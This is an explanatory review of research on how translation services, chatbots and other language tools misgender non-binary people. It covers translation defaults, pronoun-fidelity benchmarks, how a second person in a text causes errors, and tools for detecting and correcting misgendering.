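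Respondents also reported that such tools mislabel neopronouns and singular "they" as things other than people. This would be unsurprising for "xe", which is often an organisation's name in Wikipedia. Even when a tool correctly identifies a non-binary person as a person, its only labels may be "Person – male" and "Person – female".

The respondents worried most about automatic decisions. An identity check might flag an account as not belonging to a human, or a health service's website might lock someone out. An automatically built database of famous people could leave out non-binary people whose names the tool had missed.

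The evidence on names is much weaker than the evidence on pronouns, because the respondents tried only one public demonstration and did not measure error rates. Some of the errors would also affect the many men and women who write their first name as an initial. To find out whether non-binary people fare worse, researchers would need to compare error rates for their chosen names with those for equally unusual names of men and women.

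## Translation into and out of English

Respondents to the survey by Dev and colleagues ranked translation as the most harmful of the three tasks they tried. Languages mark gender in different places, which creates a difficulty that English-only tasks don't have. A program translating into English may have to supply a gender that the original left open, while one translating out of English may have to attach a gender to nouns, adjectives and verbs.

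### Into English

Turkish has one third-person singular pronoun, "o", for everyone, as do Finnish ("hän") and Estonian ("ta"). To put "O bir doktor" into English, a translator has to choose between "he is a doctor", "she is a doctor" and "they are a doctor".

For years, Google Translate assigned gender by stereotype. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, recalls that it used "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse in matching sentences. The service learns from existing translations, so it had copied their usual pairings of occupation and pronoun, much as models do when they write in English about someone whose gender is unstated.

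Translating "o bir doktor" as "he is a doctor" adds a gender that the Turkish writer left open. A Turkish speaker who checks the English by translating it back will not notice, because "he is a doctor" becomes "o bir doktor" again. The Turkish sentence also doesn't show whether the doctor uses "they" in English. Without more context, "they" is still the safest choice, because it doesn't add a gender.

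In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) tested this on 3,950 short items in six languages without gendered pronouns, including Turkish, Finnish, Estonian and Persian. Each item mentions a man and a woman and then uses the neutral pronoun for one of them, as in "Sally and Adam are rivals. O runs faster." Some items invite a stereotype, and others give no clue. Its GPT-4 results come from the June 2023 version.

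| | he | she | they | one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, stereotype items | 75.3% | 19.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4, stereotype items | 60.2% | 22.3% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Google Translate, no-clue items | 68.2% | 29.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4, no-clue items | 49.9% | 32.4% | 13.7% | 2.5% |

Both systems chose "he" more often than "she" even where the stereotype was feminine. Google Translate chose "he" 2.8 times as often as "she" in items about stereotypically feminine traits, and 5.9 times as often in items about leadership.

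Zahraei and Emami counted "they" as referring to both people, so the "they" column doesn't measure singular "they". Their correct answer was "one", as in "One runs faster", which few English speakers would write. Everyone in the test items is a man or a woman, so the test shows a strong masculine default but not how the systems would treat a non-binary person.

The default was easy to change. The researchers trained mBART-50, an open translation model, on about 5,400 examples built from 1,810 originals. Its share of neutral pronouns on stereotype items rose from under 1% to 93%, but its translations of ordinary text became slightly worse.

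Danish is a harder test because it has "han" (he), "hun" (she) and a newer neutral pronoun, "hen". A writer who uses "hen" for one person has chosen it over two gendered pronouns, so it conveys information that Turkish "o" does not. In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) put 48 Danish sentences through Google Translate, Microsoft Bing and DeepL. The services translated "hen" as "he" roughly 72% of the time and apparently never as "they". If the sentences were divided equally among the three pronouns, the result for "hen" rests on 48 translations, all judged by one English speaker. The 72% is therefore imprecise, but the absence of "they" is unlikely to be due to chance.

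### Out of English

French shows the opposite problem. The sentence below is adapted from *FairTranslate*, a set of English sentences with French translations.

| English | Masculine | Feminine | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| This | Ce | Cette | Ce.tte |
| dietitian | diététicien | diététicienne | diététicien.ne |
| is known | est connu | est connue | est connu.e |
| to their patients | de ses patients | de ses patients | de ses patients |

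In the English sentence, only "their" hints at the dietitian's gender. That hint is lost in French, because "ses" agrees with the patients and is the same whoever they belong to. French also requires a gender for "this", "dietitian" and "known", which have none in English. To translate the sentence well, a program has to link "their" to the dietitian, treat it as singular, and use that to choose the forms of the three earlier words. If it doesn't make that link, it will probably use the masculine.

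"Xe" is even harder to translate, because the program must first recognise it as a pronoun and then find a counterpart in a language that may have several competing neopronouns or none.

### How three services translated English pronouns

In their main experiment, Lauscher and colleagues translated from English into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian with the same three services, except that DeepL did not offer Farsi. They tested eight sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they", the neopronouns "xe" and "ey", the nounself pronoun "vam", an emoji and the numeral 0.

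The researchers used four sentence templates for each of the five grammatical forms of a pronoun. Half came from an existing test about occupations, and half were simpler sentences about people called Olivia and Liam. The templates produced 164 English sentences and about 2,300 translations. Native speakers of the five target languages judged whether each translation was grammatical and kept the meaning, first ignoring the pronoun and then including it. They also noted whether the service had omitted the pronoun, copied it unchanged or replaced it with something else, which the study calls translating it.

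| English pronoun | Most common treatment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| he, she | translated | 89% |
| they | translated | 90% |
| xe, ey | copied | about 58% |
| vam | copied | about 58% |
| emoji | copied | 68% |
| 0 | copied | 74% |

Omitting the pronoun was the rarest treatment. It was most common in Farsi (14%) and Italian (12%), where speakers often drop subject pronouns, so some of those omissions were harmless.

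When the translation services turned "xe" or "ey" into an existing pronoun, they used a gendered one 56% of the time. Since they translated only about four in ten of these neopronouns, perhaps a fifth of the sentences ended up with the equivalent of "he" or "she". The emoji pronoun was gendered most often, with 50% of its translated pronouns masculine and 23% feminine. These figures exclude Farsi, which has no gendered pronouns.

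"They" did better, with 65% of the resulting pronouns neutral. But that figure covers only translations containing a singular pronoun, so it excludes any in which a service translated "they" as a plural.

Unfamiliar pronouns also worsened the translation of the rest of the sentence. The share of grammatical translations was up to 16 percentage points lower than for "he" and "she", and the share that preserved the meaning, ignoring the pronoun, was up to 13 points lower. When the pronoun was counted, the gap in preserved meaning reached 47 points. Only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical.

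In the German output, "Olivia found eir ring" became "Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring", as if "Eir" were a kind of ring. In another sentence, an attendant gives a guard flowers ("gave them flowers"), and the translation made the attendant a woman and the guard a man.

The study is limited because it used single sentences and had one judge for most languages, and the services have changed since. Lauscher and colleagues also point out that a copied pronoun isn't always an error, because some people would want theirs kept.

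They also surveyed people about this, mainly through LGBTQ+ groups and a network of queer AI researchers. The paper reports 44 participants in one place and 49 in another. There was no consensus. The most popular policy was to use a pronoun in the target language that matches the person's identity, but many participants preferred to avoid gender altogether. Some used English pronouns in their own language. Others gave "er" (he) as their German pronoun but a neutral one in English, so always translating "they" as a German neopronoun would misgender them.

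Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users set how a service handles pronouns, and using wording without gender when it can't ask.

### Language models as translators

Published tests still show a masculine default in newer language models, though these write more fluently than the services of 2023. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested systems including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate on 1,827 sentences about occupations. The sentences were translated from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French, and the translations systematically favored masculine forms. The study classified the translated job titles only as masculine or feminine, so it can't show how often a model used a neutral one.

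*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) tests whether models produce a third, inclusive form in French. It contains 806 English sentences whose reference translations use inclusive French, such as the pronoun "iel" or the noun "diététicien.ne". When simply asked to translate, four open models produced an inclusive form in five, one, zero and zero of these. A longer prompt that asked for LGBTQ-friendly translation and gave examples of the forms raised the best result to 86, by Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

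Even 86 of the 806 sentences is under 11%, but the test was harsher than it looks. About 310 of the English sentences give no sign of the person's gender, so an inclusive translation is only one of several correct answers. The longer prompt also told the models to use inclusive forms "only if explicitly requested". Jourdan and colleagues explain that they had to add an instruction to use the ordinary masculine or feminine otherwise, because the models had started making every sentence neutral. The models could evidently produce neutral French but had trouble identifying when to use it.

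Jourdan and colleagues found a more basic error when they looked closely at 246 sentences with singular "they". The smallest model, Gemma 2, mostly translated the word as a plural, usually "ils", and still did so in nearly half the cases with the better prompts. They argue that the models misunderstood the English, since "ils" isn't an attempt at inclusive French for one person, but concede that a minority of the sentences could be read as either singular or plural.

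In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell if a sentence states a person's gender, and separately whether they can translate it accordingly. They used 1,500 sentences for each of four target languages (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek), nearly all from European Parliament proceedings. Half state a person's gender and half don't. Five open models had to label each sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it to match.

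The models usually labelled sentences correctly, but often wrote a gendered translation straight after labelling a sentence neutral. Labelling was easier because, in the best-performing model, it seemed to depend on spotting words such as "he" and "her", whereas neutral translation requires rewording. For "pensioners", for example, a human translator wrote "die Menschen in Rente" (people in retirement) in German and "le persone pensionate" (pensioned people) in Italian. Larger models did better, and instructions on how to reword helped them most.

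Most of these neutral sentences are about people whose gender is unknown or irrelevant, rather than a particular non-binary person. None of the three studies tested the leading closed models on singular "they" or neopronouns, so there is little evidence on how well those models translate these pronouns.

### German models need to see the neopronoun first

*GRUFF*, the German test by Mewes and colleagues, measures a skill needed to translate into German, though it doesn't test translation itself. German marks gender on articles and nouns, so "die Tierärztin" (the female vet) already takes "sie" (she). With no earlier sentence as context, the models chose the right traditional pronoun almost every time.

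The same test included gender-neutral nouns, such as "de Tierarzte", from a proposed neutral system. Mewes and colleagues counted either of two neopronouns, "xier" or "en", as correct for these nouns. The models almost never chose one on their own, but they could reproduce a neopronoun once an earlier sentence had used it for that person. Accuracy fell for every pronoun when the text also described a second person with different pronouns, and in most of the errors the models used the second person's pronoun for the first.

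Like the models without context, a program translating "xe" into German has nothing to copy, because the English text contains no German neopronoun. It is therefore unlikely to produce "xier" unaided, and "xe" doesn't indicate whether the person would want "xier", "en", "dey" or no pronoun. The user can solve both problems by stating the German pronoun in the request. If the text is about several people, the user would still need to check that the program hasn't mixed them up.

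This is an inference from a different task, in which models had to pick one of four pronouns in artificial sentences. None of the models was a chatbot or a reasoning model, so current chatbots may well do better.

### What the services offer

Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, announced that Google Translate would show both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" as translations of the Turkish "o bir doktor". He wrote that Google was already thinking about non-binary gender, but that the launch did not include it.

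The method makes it difficult to add "they" as a third option. As Johnson describes it, the program translates the sentence and checks whether it has introduced a gender that the original lacks. If so, a second model rewrites the translation in the other gender. Google trained that second model on millions of sentence pairs made by swapping masculine and feminine pronouns, so it never learned to produce "they". Google reported that the method cut bias by at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. Bias here means making a gender choice that the original doesn't specify, so showing both "he" and "she" counts as unbiased, although it leaves out anyone who uses neither.

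As of June 2026, Google's help page still described the alternatives as "both feminine and masculine" and mentioned no neutral one. Microsoft's *Bing Search* guidance describes the same practice for translation from English into Spanish, French and Italian. Its example, captured in March 2023, offers "nuestra abogada" and "nuestro abogado" for "our lawyer". DeepL has gone somewhat further in German, often including gender-fair forms among its suggested alternatives, especially for plurals.

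Some services instead ask the user which gender is meant. The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025) reports on a new feature that asks users about ambiguous passages, including references to gender. DeepL's *Clarify* page describes it as working between English and German. Fairslator, a smaller tool, detects ambiguous words such as "doctor" and asks which gender the user wants. How much these questions help non-binary people depends on whether the answers go beyond man and woman.

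### Choosing between imperfect translations

Lauscher and colleagues asked survey participants to translate "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy". German speakers used several workarounds for the lack of an equivalent to singular "they" in German.

| Method | Second half of the German sentence | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the name | also war Liam glücklich | so Liam was happy |
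| Restructure | und war deshalb froh | and was therefore glad |
| Use a general noun | deshalb war die Person glücklich | so the person was happy |
| Use a neopronoun | deswegen freut dey sich | so *dey* is pleased |

The first three are neutral rephrasings that any reader can understand, and they suit a person whose gender is unknown. Over several pages, though, the repetition becomes clumsy. They also remove a pronoun that someone may have chosen to show who they are, so a biography of a person who uses "xe" would no longer show that its subject is non-binary.

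Neopronouns and new word endings keep a person's non-binary gender visible in translation. French writers use "iel", and Italian writers replace gendered endings with an asterisk or a schwa (ə). However, some readers won't know these forms, and the rules are incomplete. *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (2024) had to invent some of the Italian forms by analogy because no source listed them all.

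Writing out both genders is more familiar, but it leaves out non-binary people. The guidelines in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) reject the generic masculine in Polish and translate "students" as "studenci" and "studentki" (male students and female students).

Keeping the English pronoun respects people who already use it in their own language, a practice that Mewes and colleagues note is part of German queer usage. But this solves the problem only for the pronoun, and if Liam is a vet, the German noun still needs an ending. A program also has to identify the word it is keeping as a pronoun, or it will produce another "Eir-Ring".

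Asking the user which form to use works best when they are writing about themselves or a friend. Someone reading a foreign news story can't know what a stranger would prefer, and a company translating a million documents has nobody to ask. A translation system could sensibly use whatever form the user supplies and rephrase neutrally otherwise, which is close to what Lauscher and colleagues recommend.

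The lack of an agreed non-binary form doesn't excuse a translation program for choosing "he". Professional translators produced neutral versions of the parliamentary sentences in all four of the languages that Savoldi and colleagues studied. In translation into English, "they" was available every time a service turned "hen" into "he". The lack of agreement is a fair objection to tests that insist on one particular neopronoun. French has "iel", "al" and "ul", and at least four ways of writing an inclusive "enseignant" (teacher), and Mewes and colleagues likewise find no consensus in German.

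The lack of agreement makes translations harder to score. When three professionals neutralised the same sentence for Savoldi and colleagues, their versions were identical in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. A test that compares a program's output with a single reference translation will therefore give many good translations low scores.

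## Keeping to a pronoun the model has been told

When a text already gives a person's pronouns, a model writing about that person in English only has to reuse them. In 2023, most language models failed to do this when the pronoun was not "he" or "she". By 2025, the best chatbots got it right almost every time in short passages about one person. Open models still make many more errors when the text also mentions a second person.

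### One test item

Each item in the test that Hossain and colleagues published in 2023 states a person's pronouns, such as "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and then gives a short passage with a gap, such as "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ___?"

The right answer is "xem". The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the object forms of 11 pronouns, including "him", "them" and "zir", and count the most probable one as its answer. For GPT-J, an open model with about six billion parameters, that was "her".

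The paper includes one example for each of the five grammatical forms. In the other four, GPT-J chose "he", "their", "his" and, correctly, "xemself". Across the five short passages, the model used four different sets of pronouns for Aamari.

The full test combines 50 sentence templates, 500 first names, 11 pronouns and 14 ways of stating them, which makes about 3.8 million items. It doesn't cover people who use more than one set of pronouns.

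### How the scores rose

In 2021, Dev and colleagues tried a similar test on BERT. Each item used the pronoun once instead of declaring it, as in "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment", and then left a blank for BERT to fill in, as in "___ was feeling sick". They used 919 first names with little or no association with gender.

The table compares their results with those of Hossain and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues, who extended the 2023 test under the name MISGENDERED+. The last row averages results over two neopronouns for BERT and eight for the other models.

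| Stated pronoun | BERT (2021) | Average of 19 models (2023) | GPT-4o (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 86.1% | 75.4% | 96.3% | 90.2% |
| she | 78.5% | 76.3% | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| they | 52.1% | 34.2% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| xe | 0% | 14.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Neopronouns, average | 0% | 7.7% | 96.8% | 97.8% |

BERT was almost certain to score zero on "xe" and "ze", because its vocabulary lacks them as whole words. The score for "they" may also be too low, unless the researchers changed "was" to "were" for those items.

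Accuracy for "they" varied widely among the models included in the 2023 average. In Meta's OPT family, it rose from 21.2% in the smallest version tested to 94.2% in the largest, and LLaMA-7B reached 92.5%. Some models small enough to run on a single computer could therefore already use "they" when told it was someone's pronoun. None of the 19 models was good at neopronouns without help. LLaMA-7B got 16.5% right, and the average was 7.7%, slightly below the 9% expected from random guessing.

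Names often overrode the stated pronoun. When the text gave someone's pronouns as he/him, the models chose "he" for 92.1% of people with typically male names but only 34.7% of those with typically female names. They did best on neopronouns with names such as Freedom, Vegas and Shell, and worst with names such as Katherine and Margaret. A non-binary person who kept a strongly gendered first name would therefore have had more trouble with these models than one who chose an unusual name.

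The wording of the declaration also mattered. Putting the pronouns in brackets after the name worked better for "they" than stating them in a separate sentence (40.9% compared with 27.4%), but worse for neopronouns (5.9% compared with 9.5%). Listing all five forms of a neopronoun instead of two roughly doubled accuracy, from 4.8% to 9.4%, probably because a declaration with only "xe/xem" leaves the model to infer "xyrs".

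Hossain and colleagues also showed three of the models some solved examples before the question. With 20 examples, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on neopronouns rose to 64.7%, but OPT's accuracy on "they" fell from 94.2% to 68.6%. GPT-J did best on neopronouns with six examples and got worse with ten or more.

### Problems with the 2025 test

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored so much higher that there was almost certainly some real improvement. The size of that improvement is harder to tell because the test changed along with the models. In 2023, the researchers ranked 11 ready-made texts by probability. Tang and colleagues used their models through the companies' own interfaces, so the models presumably wrote out their answers. A chatbot trained to follow instructions has an advantage here because it can treat the declaration as an instruction.

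The chatbots may also have been trained on the test questions. The 2023 test was public well before companies trained the 2025 models, and MISGENDERED+ reuses some of its sentences. But the task is so simple that a capable model could score close to 100% without having been trained on any of the questions.

The weakest result in the 2025 test is probably misleading. DeepSeek-V3 scored 24.0% for "they" and 46.5% for "xe", but it also scored 21.0% for "he" and 15.7% for "she". A model that writes fluent English can't be that bad at "he", so it probably misinterpreted what kind of answer the test required. After a few solved examples, its scores rose to 99.7% for "they", 92.6% for "xe" and 77.9% for "he". Tang and colleagues suggest instead that DeepSeek's training text may have contained less English, but that would not explain why a few examples raised the scores so much.

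Other errors may come from grammar rather than misgendering. Qwen-Turbo, a small model from Alibaba, was right 91.2% of the time when the gap needed a subject form such as "xe", but only 34.2% of the time when it needed a standalone possessive such as "xyrs". The published scores don't show how often the model wrote "xyr", the right pronoun in the wrong form, and how often it misgendered the person by writing "his".

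Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate with "he" than with any other pronoun, and giving it solved examples lowered its score from 90.2% to 86.4%. The names may be responsible, because MISGENDERED+ deliberately includes mismatches between names and pronouns, and a model might treat "he" for someone called Abigail as a mistake to correct.

A second task in the same paper gives some support to that explanation. It reverses the question by showing the model a sentence with a name and a pronoun and asking whether the person is most likely male, female or non-binary. When the pronoun was "he", Claude Sonnet 4 gave the expected answer, "male", 98.5% of the time for male names but only 41.7% of the time for female names. Qwen2.5-72B showed a similar gap, at 98.3% and 52.8%, but the name had almost no effect on GPT-4o's answers.

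Those answers may not have been wrong. Someone called Abigail who uses "he" could be a trans man or a non-binary person, and the sentence doesn't indicate which. The answer key also counts everyone who uses a neopronoun as non-binary, though Hossain and colleagues had warned in the original paper against inferring gender from pronouns. The published results have no separate row for "they". A model that always inferred gender from pronouns would get a perfect score, but models shouldn't do this. The task can show how strongly a name influences an answer, but not whether models understand non-binary people.

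The paper also describes this task in two incompatible ways, once as choosing a gender and once as choosing a set of pronouns. Its account of earlier research is unreliable too. It lists ChatGPT, Alpaca and Flan-T5 as models from the 2023 study, which tested none of them, and says the best reached about 75% on neopronouns. The 2023 study's own figures are a safer basis for judging progress.

### When the text mentions a second person

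When a passage mentions only one person, a model can get the pronoun right by repeating the last one it saw. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models still use the right pronoun when that shortcut fails. Its dataset, RUFF, contains over five million short texts about people in 60 occupations, and uses "he", "she", "they" and "xe".

One text begins with an accountant who "had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full". The next sentences are about a taxpayer who needed coffee because "their day had started very early". The text then returns to the accountant, who "was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns". The correct answer is "her", even though "their" is the most recent pronoun.

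Two people who filled in 600 of these gaps were each right 99.8% of the time. The models mostly did well when the text mentioned only the accountant. Adding one sentence about someone with a different pronoun lowered their accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. With five such sentences, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters was right only 37% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four pronouns.

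Gap-filling models related to BERT performed much better. MosaicBERT, which has only 137 million parameters, was still right 87% of the time with five added sentences. Gautam and colleagues suggest that such models can connect the two mentions of the accountant more closely because they process the text in both directions. But today's chatbots are left-to-right models, the kind that became steadily less accurate as the researchers added sentences.

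To find out why the models failed, the researchers recorded which pronoun each model predicted for each occupation without context. They then classed each error as a distraction, where the model used the second person's pronoun (the taxpayer's "their"), a return to the model's default pronoun (perhaps "his"), or something else. They set aside cases where the second person's pronoun was also the default. Distraction and returns to the default together accounted for 74% to 93% of the remaining errors. In the left-to-right models, distraction made up a growing share of errors as the text got longer, levelling off just below 85%.

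In texts about one person, small left-to-right models were worst at "xe", but those with at least 6.7 billion parameters did better on "xe" than on "they". BERT-large also did better on "xe", scoring 78% compared with 60% on "they". "Xe" may be easy to copy because it has few other uses, much as models did better on the distinctive German pronoun "xier" than on "en". In texts like these, models could misgender people who use "they" more often than people who use a rare pronoun.

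The test is also easier than real writing. The correct pronoun is always the first one in the text, so a model that simply copied the first pronoun would score 100%. Some sentences also give away the answer through word associations, such as "janitor" with "mopping". So many models failed anyway that they would probably do at least as badly on a meeting summary where several people appear in no fixed order.

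### Why a second person causes errors

Trinley and colleagues looked for the causes inside ten open models, using only "he", "she" and "they". They considered three mechanisms. A model could remember which pronoun belongs to which person, repeat the most recent pronoun, or fall back on the stereotype for the job. They combined these into a formula that gives each candidate pronoun *a* a score:

score(a) = w_G × [a = g] + w_R(r) × [a = r] + w_S(s) × [a = s]

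Here *g* is the pronoun the text gives for the person, *r* is the most recent pronoun and *s* is the stereotypical one. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it isn't. The weights *w* show how strongly each mechanism affects the choice of pronoun, and the researchers chose them to match the model's probabilities. Suppose a technician is "they", a customer mentioned later is "she", and the stereotype for technicians is "he". "They" then scores w_G, "she" scores w_R(she) and "he" scores w_S(he), and the predicted pronoun is the one with the highest score.

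The fitted formula matched the models' probabilities closely, with similarity scores from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing memory of the person's own pronoun from the formula changed the score by at most 0.024 in any model, and slightly improved it in two. Removing both recency and stereotype usually lowered it more, and in Qwen2.5-7B the score fell from 0.915 to 0.700. Trinley and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on recency and stereotype as shortcuts.

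This is reasonable, but their summary overstates the evidence by saying the formula "predicts" 91% to 99.5% of behaviour. Those figures measure how similar two sets of probabilities are, not how many answers the formula gets right. Even the version without recency and stereotype scored above 0.86 in nine of the ten models, so high scores are easy to get on this measure.

In a second experiment, the researchers switched off attention heads that seemed to copy the latest pronoun. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one place in a text to another. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off a single head raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 held-out texts. At least in that model, the information needed for the right answer was present, but the copying had been overriding it. Switching off such heads lowered accuracy in some other models, so this isn't a general fix.

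### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) tested whether learning to do this for mathematics, code and logic also helps models with pronouns. It compared six open models with versions that DeepSeek had trained further on 800,000 answers, three quarters of them with step-by-step reasoning.

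Accuracy rose by a relative 31% on average across six datasets, including the 2023 test and the accountant texts. One answer involved lending money to Elijah, whose pronouns are ae/aer/aer. The model compared "ae" with "he" and "they", gave their object forms as "him" and "them", and chose "aer". Among 116 answers that the extra training had corrected, 78% contained reasoning that looked plausible.

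Some of the improvement came from better instruction-following. Five of the six original models had not learned to follow instructions, and sometimes they didn't answer the question. The sixth, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, had learned to, and it became worse on the 2023 test and on texts about a single person. Adding a second person to a text still lowered accuracy after the reasoning training, and most models ended up only a little above chance on those texts.

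These open models are older than the current leading chatbots, so their scores are a poor guide to what those chatbots do now. But they show that a model can pass the one-person test and still confuse two people. A developer checking whether a new chatbot is safe for meeting notes or case files should therefore test it on texts about several people.

### Free writing

People also rarely use chatbots to fill gaps in sentences. In *I'm fully who I am*, Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023) gave models openings to continue. Their test set, TANGO, adapts sentences from the Non-Binary Wiki. Its misgendering part has 2,880 openings, 480 each for "he", "she", "they", "xe", "ey" and "fae".

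A quarter of the openings use a typically feminine name, a quarter a typically masculine name and a quarter a neutral name. The rest describe a distant acquaintance, as in "The cellist in my orchestra is a writer and they gained some fame". The researchers included these descriptions because earlier work on language suggested that people may use different pronouns for someone they hardly know.

They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, and examined ChatGPT separately. The models most often misgendered people who used neopronouns, then people who used "they", and least often people who used "he" or "she". Hossain and colleagues had found the same ranking by having models fill gaps in sentences, so the problem they found was not merely a product of artificial test sentences. Some models also made grammatical errors with neopronouns that suggested they had not recognised these as pronouns.

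### When two tests disagree

Two tests can produce similar averages but identify different failures. To check for this, Subramonian and colleagues ran the 2023 gap test, RUFF and TANGO in both formats on six open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families. They turned gap items into writing tasks by cutting the text off just before the gap and letting the model continue. They turned writing tasks into gap items by hiding a pronoun in a sentence the model had written and measuring which candidate pronoun had the highest probability under the model.

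The two methods disagreed on 20.2% of items overall and 24.2% of items with "xe". In these cases, the model preferred the right pronoun for the gap but misgendered the person in free writing, or the reverse.

Agreement on about 80% of items can happen by chance, even though it sounds fairly good. In this invented example, a model answers 100 items in both formats.

| | Right in free writing | Wrong in free writing |
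|---|---|---|
| **Right in the gap test** | 81 | 9 |
| **Wrong in the gap test** | 9 | 1 |

The methods agree on 82 items, with the model right in both on 81 and wrong in both on one. But in free writing the model is right on 90% of the items it passed in the gap test (81 of 90) and on 90% of those it failed (nine of ten). Knowing the gap result for an item therefore doesn't help a researcher predict the free-writing result.

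The Matthews correlation coefficient detects this. It is 1 when two sets of yes-or-no results match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposites. With the four cells of the table labelled *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from left to right and top to bottom, it is:

MCC = (a × d − b × c) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For the invented model, this gives (81 × 1 − 9 × 9) / √(90 × 10 × 90 × 10) = 0 / 900 = 0.

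The real results on the 2023 test were close to this. The coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, depending on the model and pronoun. Mixtral-8x22B had no coefficient for "xe" because it got every gap item right, which left no variation to compare. A gap test on these models could give a rough idea of how often they fail, but it was almost useless for predicting which people they would misgender in free writing.

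For TANGO, the correlation was moderate, between 0.40 and 0.76. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that the other tests contain sentences the models would be unlikely to write. The conversion method may also have raised the correlation for TANGO, since they took its gap sentences from the models' own writing. A model that has just written "she" will probably also rate "she" as likely in the same sentence, so the two results are not independent.

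Getting the right pronoun from a chatbot once is also little evidence that it will use the right one next time. The researchers had each model continue the same text five times, and the model sometimes used the right pronoun in one version and misgendered the person in another. On the 2023 test, results varied most for "xe".

### What people found in the generated text

Automatic scoring of free writing usually compares the first pronoun in the continuation with the person's stated pronoun. This method misses later errors, and it can wrongly report an error when the first pronoun refers to someone else.

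Two of the paper's authors therefore labelled 2,400 continuations themselves. They agreed on 96% of the pronoun labels in a shared sample. For many models, the automatic rule matched their labels less often than that.

The readers separated correct pronouns from missing ones, which the automatic rule can't do. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or job. Llama with 70 billion parameters did this particularly often for people who use "xe", even though it used the other pronouns correctly. The automatic rule counts this as success because no wrong pronoun appears, so a model that never wrote "xe" could get a perfect score.

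The models were more likely to use the pronoun if the text had already used it correctly once after introducing it. Repeating the pronoun early in a prompt may therefore help a user more than declaring it once, at least with models like these.

Extra gendered words such as "girl" appeared much more often in texts with a personal name and declared pronouns than in texts about someone's occupation. Declaring pronouns can evidently lead a model to add references to gender that the user didn't ask for.

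In some continuations, the model gave everyone the same pronouns. For example, a programmer who uses "xe" had a boss who also uses "xe". The readers did not count how often this happened. The repetition is harmless when the boss is invented, but in a report about real colleagues it would misgender someone else. In a test with only one person, a model that merely repeats the pronoun could also appear to have learned it.

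Subramonian and colleagues recommend testing a model the way people will use it. A company that uses a model to rank existing sentences can rely on the probabilities the model assigns them, while one that offers a chatbot should read the chatbot's conversations.

### Detecting and correcting misgendering

If models still misgender people, another program could check the text before anyone reads it. *MISGENDERMENDER* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2024) began by asking 33 adults in the United States whether they would want such a check. Each participant was not cisgender or had changed the gendered words they use for themselves.

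More than three quarters wanted automatic detection, wherever the text appeared. About two thirds wanted automatic correction for news articles, biographies and AI-generated text, but only half wanted it for social media, where some objected to a program rewriting what other people had said. A few preferred detection alone so that they could judge the wording for themselves.

Correction can also hide information that people need. Respondents pointed out that an edited post could make a hostile writer look like an ally. To correct text, a system needs a record of people's pronouns and gender, which someone could steal or use to target them. Even an accurate correction could out someone in a setting where they don't want to be out. Some respondents wanted the settings to vary by context, for example correcting academic citations but not job applications.

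The researchers then collected 3,790 texts about 30 public figures who had openly stated their gender. The texts came from X, YouTube and three language models. Each program received the person's name, gender and preferred terms, and had to decide whether the text misgendered them. GPT-4 did best overall.

| Source | Texts with misgendering | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X posts | 81 | 53.5% | 75.3% | 62.6% |
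| YouTube comments | 352 | 80.5% | 90.6% | 85.3% |
| Model-written text | 263 | 42.7% | 80.6% | 55.9% |

In the model-written text, GPT-4 detected about 212 of the 263 cases of misgendering but raised roughly 280 false alarms. It misread quotations and questions, flagged a sentence that mentioned an old description only to reject it, and sometimes misidentified whom a pronoun referred to. More than a quarter of the model-written texts contained misgendering, but the researchers had written prompts meant to produce difficult cases, so this isn't a normal error rate.

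Google's Perspective, a tool for detecting abusive language, caught none of the misgendering in model-written text. That text was polite, and Perspective detected misgendering only in text that was also abusive in other ways. An abuse filter therefore can't replace a check for misgendering.

GPT-4 was much better at correction. It fixed the misgendering in 97% of the texts and made unnecessary changes in 4.6%. A simpler program that swapped words from a list fixed 78.7% and made unnecessary changes in 28.1%. Both programs had an easier task than a real editor because they received only texts that people had already identified as misgendering someone. If GPT-4 had first had to find the errors, it would have fixed about 78% of them, assuming it was equally good at correcting those it found and those it missed. It would also have received hundreds of texts that needed no correction.

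Most of the texts were single sentences without context, which led to some strange results. One sentence filed under the actor Elliot Page was about a missionary born in 1846. GPT-4 changed "she" to "he" and added a sentence about Page's film career, so the edited text described Page as a nineteenth-century missionary.

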